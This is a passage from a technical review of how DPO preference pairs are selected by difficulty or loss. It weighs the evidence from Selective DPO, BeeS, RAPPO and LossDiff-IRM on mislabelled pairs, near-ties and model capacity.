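Models may rank pairs by difficulty in the same order but have different cut-offs between easy and hard. Gao and colleagues compared Qwen-2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on Argilla-dpo-mix-7k. They counted the lowest-loss 63.7%, 71.2% and 81.3% of pairs, respectively, as easy, based on how much data each model could use before its performance declined. Pairs that were easy for a smaller model were usually easy for a larger one, and pairs that were hard for a larger model were usually hard for a smaller one. This pattern fits a common ranking, although some of the overlap comes from the sizes of the sets, since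 a randomly chosen pair has an 81.3% chance of being easy for the largest model.

Different cut-offs can't explain the findings of Zhang and colleagues, however, because their selection method discards fixed percentages of pairs at both ends of each ranking. If every model ranked the pairs identically, models with the same percentages would keep the same pairs. But the overlap between the selected sets varied, so the rankings must have differed. The overlap was higher within a family of models, such as Pythia, than between families.

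Differences between two models' selections are not enough to show that a pair helps one model and harms the other. Two random selections of 64% of the data, a typical share for this method, would have 64% of their pairs in common. Two runs of the same model would also disagree about some pairs near the cut-offs. A direct test would be to train both models on the pairs that only one model's selection keeps and check whether one improves while the other gets worse.

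Timing could explain part of the disagreement. Suppose two models learn all pairs in the same order, but one learns faster. After 500 steps, the faster model has a margin of 4 on some pair and the slower one has a margin of 0. With the same inner product, the pair's influence is more than 25 times as high in the slower model, because the faster one has little left to learn from it. Two models can therefore share a learning order and still differ greatly in how much a pair influences them at a given moment. Any difference between families that timing doesn't explain must come from the order itself. The evidence of Gao and colleagues allows for this, since it is clearest for runs of the same model.

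### What the late pairs contain

Reading the late pairs gives some idea of why they are learned late. Gao and colleagues print examples from three points in Mistral's held-out loss ranking on Argilla-dpo-mix-7k. About 60% of the way from easiest to hardest, where they saw performance begin to decline, the labels look right and the tasks are demanding. One task is to add 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012. The chosen response gives the correct total, while the rejected one misreads both numbers. Another task is to translate from Japanese into Filipino.

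Another example from the same point is less clear-cut. In the prompt, a team of cheerleaders is cheering at a sporting event, and the question is whether it follows that cheerleaders are lying down in the locker room. The chosen response is "no", and the rejected one is that it is impossible to tell. The label is right if both sentences describe the same people at the same moment, but a careful reader who didn't assume this could prefer the rejected response.

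Gao and colleagues consider two of their three examples from the top of the ranking mislabelled. One is the pair about World Cup tickets. In the other, the prompt asks for punctuation in a line about a ferry trip. The rejected response gives only the punctuated line, while the chosen one adds a long passage about the Pacific coast of North America. These examples suggest that difficult tasks are a more common cause in the middle of the ranking and doubtful labels a more common one at the top. But six pairs from one model and one dataset are far too few to estimate how common each cause is.

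Gao and colleagues also looked for differences between easy, medium and difficult pairs. Difficult pairs tended to have longer responses, and the reward model ArmoRM more often scored their rejected response above the chosen one. However, the distributions for the three groups overlapped too much for either measure to replace held-out loss. The gap between GPT-4's ratings of the two responses was no better as a substitute.

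These comparisons count against the simplest explanations. If nearly all difficult pairs were reversed, a competent reward model should prefer the rejected response in most of them. If nearly all were near-ties, GPT-4 should rate their responses more alike than those of easy pairs. The paper reports neither pattern clearly. GPT-4's ratings are also a limited check on the labels, because the labels often come from those ratings. Zhang and colleagues explain that in UltraFeedback-binarized, the chosen response is the one of four that GPT-4 scored highest, and the rejected response is a random pick from the other three. If a label is wrong because GPT-4 misjudged the responses, its scores can't reveal the error. The random pick also produces some near-ties, because it sometimes selects a response that scored almost as well as the best.

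Estimates of natural label error, such as those Pan and colleagues made with Cleanlab, also depend on the judge, because another model would flag different labels. Gao and colleagues used ArmoRM to look for wrong labels in UltraFeedback-binarized and swapped the ones it flagged before DPO. This raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 15.4% for Mistral and from 18.2% to 19.1% for Llama 3. The gains may have been small because most of the flagged labels were wrong but had done little harm. Or many of the flagged labels may have been correct, so that the swaps introduced about as many errors as they fixed. In that case, the share of labels that conflict with a reward model would be a poor estimate of the share that are wrong.

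### Rankings that DPO leaves unchanged

A pair may also be hard for a model to learn because of the model's state before preference training. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, examined whether models learn to assign a higher probability to the chosen response than to the rejected one. They trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between assistant responses, and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. In Pythia, at the step with the lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the rankings that the starting model got wrong. It had mostly increased the margins of pairs that the starting model already ranked correctly.

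This measure of success differs from the sign of the margin. Let c be the starting model's log-ratio in favour of the rejected response:

c = log(π₀(y⁻)/π₀(y⁺))

The DPO margin is then m = β · [log(π(y⁺)/π(y⁻)) + c]. The trained model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one only if the logarithm inside the brackets is zero or more, which means that m ≥ βc. In terms of the loss, Chen and colleagues' condition for a correct ranking is

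per-pair loss ≤ −log σ(βc)

Suppose that β = 0.1 and that the chosen response is 20 tokens longer than the rejected one. If the starting model gives each extra token a log-probability of −2 and the responses are otherwise equally probable, then c = 40. The ranking changes only when the margin reaches 4, which corresponds to a loss of 0.018. At a margin of 2, the loss would be only 0.13 and the pair would look well learned, but the model would still give the rejected response e^20 times the probability of the chosen one.

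The loss fell on most of the wrongly ranked pairs while their ranking stayed the same, so the finding doesn't mean that more than 90% of them kept a high loss. A wrong ranking is also weak evidence of a wrong label, because long responses have low probabilities whatever their quality. On one dataset, Chen and colleagues found that Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 42% of pairs correctly by raw probability and 54% after correcting for length.

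For near-ties, an unchanged ranking can even be the right outcome. Chen and colleagues show that perfect DPO training on a pair multiplies the starting model's ratio π₀(y⁺)/π₀(y⁻) by

(P/(1 − P))^(1/β)

where P is the share of judges who prefer the chosen response. At β = 0.1, this factor is about 177,000 if 77% of judges agree, but only about 7 if 55% do. If the starting model considers the rejected response 100 times as probable, perfect training would reverse the ranking in the first case and leave it unchanged in the second.

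Chen and colleagues also read some of the pairs. Those that their formula identifies as hard to learn were much longer than the easy ones, and the easy ones generally had less ambiguous labels. The formula partly explains the difference in length, since longer responses allow larger values of c, but it doesn't explain the difference in ambiguity, which suggests that some of the hard pairs are near-ties.

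### Minority views among the high-loss pairs

Some labels conflict with the rest of the dataset because they reflect a less common view. In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) deliberately built two preference datasets containing such labels. One starts from surveys of opinion on global issues in the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. GPT-3.5 turned the survey questions into short dialogues and wrote responses expressing each possible answer. The chosen responses follow each country's distribution of opinion, and each rejected response expresses a different opinion selected at random. The other dataset is built similarly from film reviews, with ratings as the opinions.

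When GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B were trained with DPO, the margin rose on test pairs whose chosen response expressed the most common belief in a group. On pairs whose chosen response expressed the least common belief, the margin stayed negative and kept falling. By the small-loss criterion, these minority pairs would look more and more like mistakes, although each label correctly records what someone in the group believes.

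A perfect fit would also produce a negative margin, so this is not necessarily the failure of DPO that Yao and colleagues take it to be. Suppose 10% of people in a country hold view A and 50% hold view B. With randomly selected alternatives, pairs that favour B over A are five times as common as pairs that favour A over B. The best-fitting model then assigns a probability of one sixth to a label favouring A, which corresponds to a margin of −1.6 and a loss of 1.79. Only a margin well below −1.6 would show that the model was exaggerating the majority's lead.

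How much this matters for ordinary datasets depends on who labelled them. The labels in UltraFeedback-binarized come from GPT-4's scores, so they don't directly record disagreements between people. HH-RLHF and TL;DR have human labels, and some of their high-loss pairs may well reflect minority tastes or values. Most preference datasets give only one label per pair, or only the majority's choice, so a developer usually can't check how many people would agree with a suspicious label.

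## Experiments that remove the hardest pairs

A developer who can't tell why a pair has a high loss can still delete it and see whether the trained model improves. Gao and colleagues used this idea in a method called Selective DPO. Deleting the hardest half of UltraFeedback-binarized produced a much better model than training on the whole dataset. They argue that the deleted pairs did harm mainly because they were too hard for the model, and less because they were mislabelled. The evidence that deletion helps is much stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

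### Selective DPO

Selective DPO ranks every pair by its average held-out loss and keeps the τ% with the lowest loss. It then runs ordinary DPO on those pairs for one epoch, from the easiest to the hardest. Gao and colleagues set τ to 50 for UltraFeedback-binarized. The scoring models start from the same fine-tuned model as the final one, so the ranking reflects which pairs are hard for that model.

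Counting the six scoring models, the method takes about 3.5 times as much training as one epoch of ordinary DPO. Gao and colleagues estimate that reproducing it for a 7-billion-parameter model takes about eight hours on an H100 processor.

### Leaving pairs out or putting them last

Because the method both deletes pairs and sorts the rest, Gao and colleagues ran a comparison to separate the two effects. They trained four models, Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, in three ways:

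- on all pairs in random order, which is ordinary DPO
- on all pairs, from the lowest held-out loss to the highest
- on the easiest pairs only, in random order (60% of Argilla-dpo-mix-7k or 50% of UltraFeedback-binarized)

They repeated each run with three random seeds and tested the models at several points during training. The score was the win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts, with the reward model ArmoRM as judge.

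In the sorted runs, performance dropped once training reached the difficult pairs. On UltraFeedback-binarized, these pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% across the four models. Training on the easy pairs in random order worked about as well as training on them in sorted order, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the difficult pairs. Testing during training also helps control for the amount of training, because a randomly ordered run has seen a random half of the data by the halfway point.

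The drop was larger on UltraFeedback-binarized than on Argilla-dpo-mix-7k. Gao and colleagues connect this to the known labelling errors in UltraFeedback-binarized. If those errors explain the difference, they must also explain part of the drop on that dataset.

### Benchmark results

In the final tests, Gao and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback-binarized and evaluated them with the standard AlpacaEval 2 procedure. The table gives length-controlled and raw win rates in per cent. WPO is a variant of DPO that gives pairs different weights.

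| Method | Mistral-7B: length-controlled / raw | Llama-3-8B: length-controlled / raw |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 / 6.2 | 6.2 / 4.6 |
| DPO | 15.1 / 12.5 | 18.2 / 15.5 |
| SimPO | 21.5 / 20.8 | 22.0 / 20.3 |
| WPO | 24.4 / 23.7 | 23.1 / 22.2 |
| Selective DPO | 27.1 / 28.9 | 24.9 / 25.3 |

Selective DPO also raised the win rate on Arena-Hard from 10.4% to 17.0% for Mistral and from 15.9% to 24.1% for Llama. On MT-Bench, where scores are close together, the grade GPT-4 gave rose only from 7.3 to 7.4 for Mistral and from 7.7 to 8.0 for Llama.

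The paper's headline improvement of 9–16% is in raw win rates. After correcting for length, the gains over DPO are 12.0 points for Mistral and 6.7 for Llama, roughly 30% smaller in both cases. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO favours longer responses and suggest that a bias in the data is the reason. The scoring models may learn to favour length, so that pairs with a longer chosen response get a low loss and are more likely to stay in the dataset. The final model would then train on data with a stronger length bias than the original. Length-controlled scores can't show whether the selection has had this effect.

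The DPO results in the table come from the paper that introduced SimPO, whereas Gao and colleagues trained the Selective DPO models themselves and tried five learning rates. Some of the 12-point gap could therefore come from differences in training. The three-way comparison is better evidence because Gao and colleagues tuned the learning rate for ordinary DPO and used it unchanged for the other two runs.

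The cut-off of 50% also came from the three-way comparison, which used the same 805 prompts as the final AlpacaEval 2 test. Choosing one number this way is unlikely to account for a gain of 12 points, but it somewhat inflates the reported result. This inflation matters more for the comparison with WPO, where Selective DPO leads by only 2.7 and 1.8 length-controlled points.

ArmoRM is a more serious problem for the exploratory experiments. Its rankings contradict the labels more often on hard pairs than on easy ones, so a model trained on hard pairs would get lower scores from it even if people liked the responses just as much. The experiments on why hard pairs do harm, and on how the harm depends on model size, relied on ArmoRM. The final tests don't have this problem because they used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

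### What the deleted pairs were teaching

Removing hard pairs can also weaken a model's skills. Gao and colleagues tested their models on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. Mistral scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. When they kept 60% of the pairs instead of 50%, the Selective DPO score rose to 28.6%.

They give two reasons for the low score. Mathematical pairs are often difficult, so the filter removes many of them. The model also often gave the right answer in a conversational style when the test required a fixed format, so the drop overstates how much mathematical ability the model lost.

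Even so, the pairs between the 50% and 60% marks apparently helped on academic tests. The Mistral model trained on 60% of the data averaged 62.1% over six such tests, the highest of all the Mistral versions, compared with 60.5% for DPO and 58.4% for the version trained on 50%. The other three models also scored lower on GSM8K after Selective DPO than after DPO, by 0.8 to 6.1 points. A cut-off that works best for conversation may therefore remove correct pairs that teach other skills.

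### Swapping the hardest 40%

Gao and colleagues ran three tests of other explanations for the harm, using Mistral on Argilla-dpo-mix-7k. In one, they swapped the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs, but performance still dropped.

The hardest 40% of the dataset is about 2,800 pairs. If a share q of these pairs had the wrong label, swapping their labels leaves a share of 1 − q wrong.

| Share mislabelled, q | Wrong labels before the swap | Wrong labels after the swap |
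|---|---|---|
| 10% | 280 | 2,520 |
| 30% | 840 | 1,960 |
| 50% | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 70% | 1,960 | 840 |

The test is good evidence that q was not above one half. But it can't distinguish a dataset in which 10% of the difficult pairs were mislabelled from one in which 30% were, even though 30% would mean that at least 12% of all labels were wrong. Near-ties make the test even less informative, because swapping them changes little.

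The 40% cut also included many pairs whose tasks are demanding but whose labels are probably right. It may even have included pairs on which the scoring models agreed with the label. For example, if the scoring models ranked 75% of held-out pairs as labelled, only 25% of pairs would have a negative margin, so the remaining 15% in the cut would have a positive margin. Swapping only the hardest 5% or 10% would have been a fairer test, because Gao and colleagues found labels that looked wrong in that range.

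If nearly all the labels had been right, reversing 2,800 of them should have made the drop much steeper, so the size of the change would also be evidence about the labels. Gao and colleagues conclude only that the swap did not lessen the drop.

### Mixing the pairs and changing the learning rate

Another possibility is that difficult pairs differ in kind from easy ones, and that a model forgets what it learned from the easy pairs when training moves on to the difficult ones. To test this, Gao and colleagues filled a share ε of every batch with randomly chosen pairs and took the rest in order of difficulty. This kept both kinds of pair in use throughout training, but the model did no better than with a strict order.

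This is evidence against the explanation that an abrupt change in the data caused forgetting. The three-way comparison had already suggested the same, because ordinary DPO (the case where ε = 1) also did worse than training on the easy pairs alone.

Neither result rules out harm from a difference in content. The chosen response in the World Cup pair has the chatty style of the rejected responses in the easiest pairs, and putting both kinds of pair in the same batch doesn't resolve the conflict between their labels. Such harm would be consistent with the paper's description of the hardest pairs, which calls them "likely mislabeled" and also mentions distribution shifts and complex concepts.

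Finally, Gao and colleagues raised and lowered the learning rate, which neither prevented nor delayed the drop. If the drop came from moving too far from the starting model, smaller steps should have postponed it, so the result suggests that the cause lies in the pairs themselves. But the cause could be wrong labels, near-ties or overly hard pairs, and this test can't distinguish between them.

The experiments all used β = 0.01, a low value that allowed the model to change a great deal in response to its training pairs. It would be useful to know whether difficult pairs do as much damage at the usual 0.1.

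### Larger models can use more of the data

The best evidence that some pairs exceed a model's capacity comes from comparing Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes. Gao and colleagues trained each model ten times on Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, again from easy to hard. They then fitted a parabola to the win rates and took its peak as the best share of data to use.

| Model size | Best share of the data |
|---|---|
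| 3 billion | 64% |
| 7 billion | 71% |
| 14 billion | 81% |

Wrong labels alone would not obviously produce this pattern, because a label doesn't become correct when a larger model trains on it. If all three models ranked the pairs in the same order, the smallest should train on only the easiest 64%, while the largest could also benefit from the next 17%. That 17% is about half of the 36% that harm the smallest model, and its usefulness to the largest suggests that its labels are mostly right. The remaining 19% harmed all three models, and it is unclear from the results why.

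But each model had its own ranking, based on scoring models of its own size. Suppose that 15% of the labels are wrong and only those pairs are harmful. If the small scoring models spread them over the top 36% of the ranking, and the large ones concentrate them in the top 19%, performance would start to decline at 64% for the small model and 81% for the large one. This difference would come from the larger models being better at detecting errors, not from a greater capacity to learn from hard pairs. The overlap between different models' difficult pairs makes such an extreme case unlikely, but better error detection could explain some of the difference.

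Using a parabola adds uncertainty. A parabola is symmetric around its peak, so the peak's position depends on how quickly the model improves at the start as well as on where it begins to decline. A model could therefore have a later peak only because it learned more slowly. The learning-rate test makes this explanation less likely, but it used only Mistral.

In a related experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on pairs in the order set by 3-billion-parameter scoring models. It benefited moderately, though slightly less than from its own ranking. This is encouraging for developers who want to use less compute for scoring. Both explanations predict the slightly smaller benefit, because the smaller models might have different limits or might be worse at finding wrong labels.

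The reverse experiment would better distinguish the two explanations. It would train a 3-billion-parameter model on the pairs that a 14-billion-parameter model found easiest. If the capacity explanation is right, the smaller model should do worse than with its own ranking, because some of the selected pairs would be too hard for it. If high loss mostly reflects wrong labels, the larger model's ranking should work at least as well.

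### Training on the highest-loss pairs alone

If overly hard pairs are those a model can't learn, a model trained only on them should improve slowly. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of experiment in *Less is More*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with DPO on 2,000 random pairs from each dataset, then used it to compute the margin of every pair. The ranking resembles the one in Selective DPO, although it comes from a single scoring model with little training.

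They then removed extreme outliers, selected 2,000 pairs from different parts of the ranking, and trained the same 3-billion-parameter base model on each selection. GPT-4 judged the results. The table gives win rates in per cent.

| Training pairs | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most positive margins | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Margins near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Most negative margins | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
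| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Whole dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Training on the pairs with the most negative margins produced by far the worst models. Models trained on pairs with margins near zero, which should include many near-ties, were only 3 to 6 points worse than models trained on random pairs. So a developer trying to prevent damage should pay more attention to pairs whose labels the scoring model strongly contradicts than to pairs whose two responses it scores about equally.

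The training loss fell as quickly on the most negative pairs as on the most positive ones, but stayed high on the pairs near zero. Deng and colleagues point out that this contradicts the idea that high-loss pairs are difficult to learn. The result would be expected if the negative pairs were nearly the reverse of the positive ones, consistently favouring responses of the kind rejected in most of the dataset. Reversed labels or a group of annotators with unusual tastes would produce this pattern.

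However, a quick fall in training loss doesn't show that the model learned the right thing. With the two page-long proofs, a small model could fit the correct label by learning to prefer untidy layouts. It would then get worse at everything else, even though the label was correct and the loss fell. Deng and colleagues also tested only the 2,000 pairs at the extreme end of the ranking, about 3% of UltraFeedback, whereas Gao and colleagues deleted half of the dataset. Wrong labels and unusual preferences could make up most of the top few per cent, while correctly labelled but demanding tasks make up most of the rest.

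Selecting the pairs with the lowest losses did not always work well either. On TL;DR, training on these pairs gave a win rate almost 16 points below that of training on random pairs. The scoring model may have learned a superficial feature of the summaries from its 2,000 examples, and selecting the pairs that best fitted this feature would have reinforced it.

### Keeping the tenth with the largest margins

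To make the selection more reliable, Deng and colleagues combine the scoring model's margin with one from a separate reward model. Each margin m becomes a probability that the label is right:

p = (m + 2) / (U + 2)

where U is an upper limit that depends on the distribution of margins. Margins below −2 count as −2, and those above U count as U. The two probabilities then combine as

P = p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

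If U is 10, a pair with two margins of 7 gets a combined probability of 90%, while a pair with margins of 9 and −1 gets only 50%. A margin of zero becomes a probability of 17%, so a near-tie counts as evidence against the label. The method, BeeS, keeps the pairs with the highest combined probability. In the small-scale test, it raised the win rate on TL;DR to 83.3%, compared with 66.3% for the reward model alone and 30.8% for the scoring model alone.

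The theory behind BeeS concerns errors that shrink a model's estimates of how much better one response is than another. Suppose the true reward gap in a comparison is 1, but an error adds 2 to the gap for half of the labels and subtracts 2 for the other half. The labels then reflect a gap of either 3 or −1, so the better response wins 95% or 27% of the time. The average is 61%, which corresponds to an estimated gap of only 0.45. Keeping the pairs with large measured gaps raises the estimate, because their errors mostly favour the better response. The estimate can also end up too high. If only the pairs with a gap of 3 remain, it is 3. Deng and colleagues accept that training on such data needs regularisation or early stopping.

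In the main tests they kept 6,000 pairs, about 10% of UltraFeedback, and trained for two epochs. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates.

| Model | Whole dataset: length-controlled / raw | BeeS: length-controlled / raw |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 17.3 / 15.3% | 19.5 / 19.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 28.6 / 26.5% | 30.0 / 30.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.0 / 18.8% | 26.0 / 20.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.7 / 38.2% | 46.2 / 43.8% |
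| Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct | 50.0 / 46.8% | 50.2 / 49.7% |

A selected tenth of the data matched or beat the whole dataset in every case. For Llama-3-8B, selecting by the scoring model's margin alone gave 19.3% after correcting for length, almost the same as BeeS. A random tenth gave 12.3%, so the benefit did not come from using less data.

The results for the two Qwen models fit the claim that larger models can use harder pairs. Deleting 90% of the data raised the length-controlled score by 6.5 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and by 0.2 points for the 14-billion-parameter model. This support is weak because Deng and colleagues did not repeat their runs. They describe such experiments as costly and relatively robust, but some of the differences in the table are small enough to be due to the random seed.

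Deng and colleagues also tried the method on pairs that the model generates itself. In each of three rounds, the model wrote several responses to 20,000 prompts, and a reward model picked the chosen and rejected ones. Keeping only 5,000 pairs per round raised the final length-controlled win rate from 29.0% to 32.3% for Llama-3-8B and from 44.5% to 48.5% for the Instruct version. In the first round, however, selection lowered the result for Llama-3-8B from 17.6% to 16.4%. Human annotation errors can't explain the deleted pairs, because no human annotators were involved. Deng and colleagues attribute the benefit to removing pairs with small margins, which often had poor prompts.

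Training only on easy pairs can degrade a model's output when β is small. With β at 0.01 and two epochs on 6,000 pairs with large margins, models sometimes produced repeated or chaotic text, and their win rates fell by more than 10 points. In Mistral, the average log-probability of the chosen responses fell from about −400 to −1,400, and that of the rejected ones from −600 to −4,600. The average margin was therefore about 0.01 × (4,000 − 1,000) = 30, which corresponds to a loss of practically zero. A low training loss on a filtered dataset thus does not guarantee that the model still writes well. A lower learning rate or a single epoch avoided the problem, and Gao and colleagues used one epoch.

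### Filtering during training

Selective DPO and BeeS both need trained scoring models before the main run. RAPPO, a method that Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026) present in *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest*, filters each batch during training instead:

1. For each pair, compute the ratio π₀(y⁺)/π₀(y⁻) of the probabilities that the starting model gives to the chosen and rejected responses.
2. Set aside the pairs whose ratio is at most a threshold, usually 1. These are the pairs that the starting model ranks against the label.
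3. Among these pairs, delete the q with the highest current loss.
4. Train on the rest of the batch.

The starting model's ranking adds information that the DPO loss leaves out, because the current log-ratio of the two responses is m/β plus the starting model's log-ratio. For example, two pairs can both have a margin m of −0.5 at β = 0.1, so m/β is −5. If the starting model's log-ratio is −20 for the first pair and 20 for the second, the current log-ratios are −25 and 15. The current model then strongly prefers the rejected response in the first pair and the chosen response in the second, although both pairs have the same DPO loss. RAPPO can delete only the first pair.

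This protects some correct pairs from deletion, but the starting model gives long responses low probabilities whatever their quality. Its ranking will therefore usually put a pair with a much longer chosen response in the group that RAPPO can delete from, and the filter may push the model towards shorter answers.

Zhu and colleagues tested how well each method controls the sentiment and toxicity of generated text. They report a reward of 1.551 for DPO, 1.554 for SimPO and 1.681 for their best version of RAPPO. The share of toxic outputs was 6.3% with DPO and 2.3% with RAPPO. They also varied the number of deleted pairs.

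| Pairs deleted per batch | Reward, batches of 16 | Reward, batches of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO baseline | 1.660 | 1.554 |
| 1 | 1.702 | 1.663 |
| 2 | 1.748 | 1.679 |
| 4 | 1.733 | 1.681 |
| 8 | 1.711 | 1.643 |

At both batch sizes, deleting an eighth of the batch gave the best result, a much smaller share than the half that Selective DPO deletes. With batches of 32, deleting a single pair produced 85% of the largest gain. Perhaps a few extreme pairs cause most of the harm. But deleting one pair improved on the baseline by 0.109, while deleting two instead of one added only 0.016, so the baseline may differ from RAPPO in more than the filter.

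Changing the threshold from 1 to 0.8 or 1.2 made little difference, but this is not strong evidence that the threshold is well chosen. These changes shift the threshold's logarithm by only about 0.2, while the log-ratios of long responses can differ from zero by 20 or more, so very few pairs would change groups.

On PKU-SafeRLHF, Zhu and colleagues report a helpfulness score of 0.693, 34.8% higher than DPO's, and a harmlessness score of 0.357, 21.0% lower than DPO's. They count both as gains, so a lower harmlessness score is presumably better on their scale.

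Zhu and colleagues also claim on theoretical grounds that, compared with other ways of selecting pairs from a batch, RAPPO should give the largest expected decrease in the objective for a small training step, with the least variation. They also bound the generalisation error, the gap between the loss on training pairs and on new ones, and describe their bound as tighter than the one for ordinary DPO. The argument uses uniform stability, a measure of how much the trained model can change when one training pair is replaced. Deleting high-loss pairs plausibly helps here, because under DPO they can change the model most.

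However, a tighter bound limits how large the error can be but doesn't prove that the actual error is smaller. Stability also doesn't depend on why a pair has a high loss. Deleting a correctly labelled pair that the model gets badly wrong also reduces the influence of single examples, even if the model would have learned something useful from it.

Deleting a fixed number of pairs per batch also has the drawback that the number of reversed pairs varies between batches. If 10% of labels are reversed, a batch of 32 contains about three reversed pairs on average, but about 3% of batches contain none and others contain six or more. The filter deletes the same number from every batch if enough pairs fall below the threshold. If it uses the DPO loss from the first batch onward, it also initially has no basis for choosing which pairs to delete, because all the losses are equal.

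### Cutting both ends of the ranking

Zhang and colleagues delete the easiest pairs as well as the hardest. Because training on the most influential pairs had led to overfitting, their selection method, LossDiff-IRM, keeps only the middle of two rankings. One ranks pairs by the margin m. The other ranks them by the difference

LossDiff = loss under the current model − loss under a model trained on the validation pairs

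If a pair has a loss of 0.9 under the current model and 0.5 under the validation model, the difference is 0.4. A positive difference suggests that learning from the validation pairs also helps with this one. Computing both scores for 5,000 pairs with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model took about five minutes, compared with ten hours for influence itself.

The procedure reserves 20% of UltraFeedback-binarized as validation data and trains the model on the rest for one epoch to obtain the scores. It then keeps the pairs in the middle range of both rankings, 52% to 64% of the data depending on the model, and trains on them for two epochs. Zhang and colleagues tested five models with DPO and with SLiC, an older method with a different loss. The table gives length-controlled win rates for Llama-3.1-8B with DPO, measured against the model before preference training.

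| Training data | UltraFeedback test | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 77.6% | 78.4% | 81.4% |
| Random 64% | 74.8% | 75.9% | 81.3% |
| Highest-ranked 64% by a reward model | 82.7% | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| LossDiff-IRM, 64% | 84.0% | 87.1% | 88.4% |

Zhang and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 13.58% over training on all the data. An increase from 77.6% to 84.0%, for example, counts as 8.2%. The average increase across all their models and benchmarks and both training methods is about 9 percentage points.

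They interpret the results as evidence that a pair's value depends on the model being trained. The comparison with the reward model only partly supports this, because the reward model's selection doesn't depend on which model is being trained, yet it still achieved a good share of the improvement. On the UltraFeedback test, the reward model's selection gained 5.1 points over the full dataset, compared with 6.4 for LossDiff-IRM. On Arena-Hard, the gains were 2.9 and 7.0 points.

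Zhang and colleagues also trained on the deleted pairs alone. For Llama with DPO, the win rates were 64.3% on the UltraFeedback test and 61.2% on AlpacaEval, far below the results for the selected pairs but above 50%, so the model still improved. If most of the deleted pairs had been reversed, training on them should have made the model worse. But the deleted set also contained the easiest pairs, which may have produced the improvement and masked any harm from the hardest ones.

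LossDiff-IRM deletes the pairs with the largest margins, whereas BeeS keeps them, and both beat training on the full dataset. The margins are not quite comparable, because Zhang and colleagues compute them with a model that has already trained on the pairs for an epoch, so a very large margin may mean that the model has little left to learn from a pair. Alternatively, both methods may gain mainly by deleting the pairs with the lowest margins, and their treatment of the easiest pairs may matter less. Deleting only the pairs with the lowest margins in the same setup would test this, but Zhang and colleagues cut equal shares from both ends when they varied the width of the middle range for Llama.

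## Experiments that keep or prefer the hardest pairs

The filters described so far all delete at least some of the pairs with the lowest margins. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) instead trained only on the 10% of pairs in each dataset with the lowest margins. The resulting models often matched or beat models trained on all the data.

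### Training on the lowest tenth

Qi and colleagues score a dataset with a model that has already been through preference training. By default this is a Llama 3 model after repeated rounds of DPO, and the starting model in the margin formula is the version from before those rounds. They keep the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins. The model they then train can differ from the scoring model in size or family.

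They tested the rule on SHP (385,000 pairs labelled by people) and on three datasets with automatically generated preferences: Skywork (77,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (61,000) and RLHFlow (100,000). With each dataset, they trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model as a reward model and measured its accuracy on RewardBench, a set of comparisons covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. They also used each dataset to run DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model fine-tuned as part of the Tülu 3 project, and evaluated the result on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o as the judge.

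The five baselines were the whole dataset, a random tenth of it, ZIP, DiverseEvol and SDPO. ZIP selects text that is hard to compress, and DiverseEvol repeatedly adds the examples least like those it already has. For SDPO, Qi and colleagues cite the Selective DPO paper by Gao and colleagues, but they describe SDPO as favouring pairs with a large policy margin and low reward-model uncertainty, while Selective DPO ranks pairs by held-out loss. Qi and colleagues also kept only 10% of the data under SDPO, whereas Gao and colleagues kept half and found that keeping too few pairs hurt performance. The SDPO results are therefore weak evidence about Selective DPO.

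The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates after DPO, length-controlled first and then raw.

| Dataset | Lowest-margin tenth | Whole dataset | Random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 / 16.7% | 17.8 / 16.5% | 16.6 / 15.5% |
| Skywork | 20.6 / 19.4% | 18.1 / 17.5% | 19.6 / 18.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 / 19.5% | 18.4 / 16.8% | 17.5 / 17.5% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 / 19.4% | 18.7 / 17.9% | 18.6 / 18.1% |

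The lowest-margin tenth beat the whole dataset in seven of these eight comparisons and lost the eighth by 0.03 points. It beat a random tenth by only 0.9 to 1.3 length-controlled points. A raw win rate of 18% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so no single lead is convincing, although all four favour the lowest-margin tenth. Every selection method raised the model's score from 2.6% before preference training to between 16% and 21%, so most of the improvement came from DPO itself rather than from the choice of pairs.

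For reward models, the lowest-margin tenth usually fell short of the whole dataset.

| Dataset | Lowest-margin tenth | Whole dataset | Random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 70.1% | 68.8% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 78.1% | 71.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 73.9% | 70.2% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 75.6% | 73.9% |

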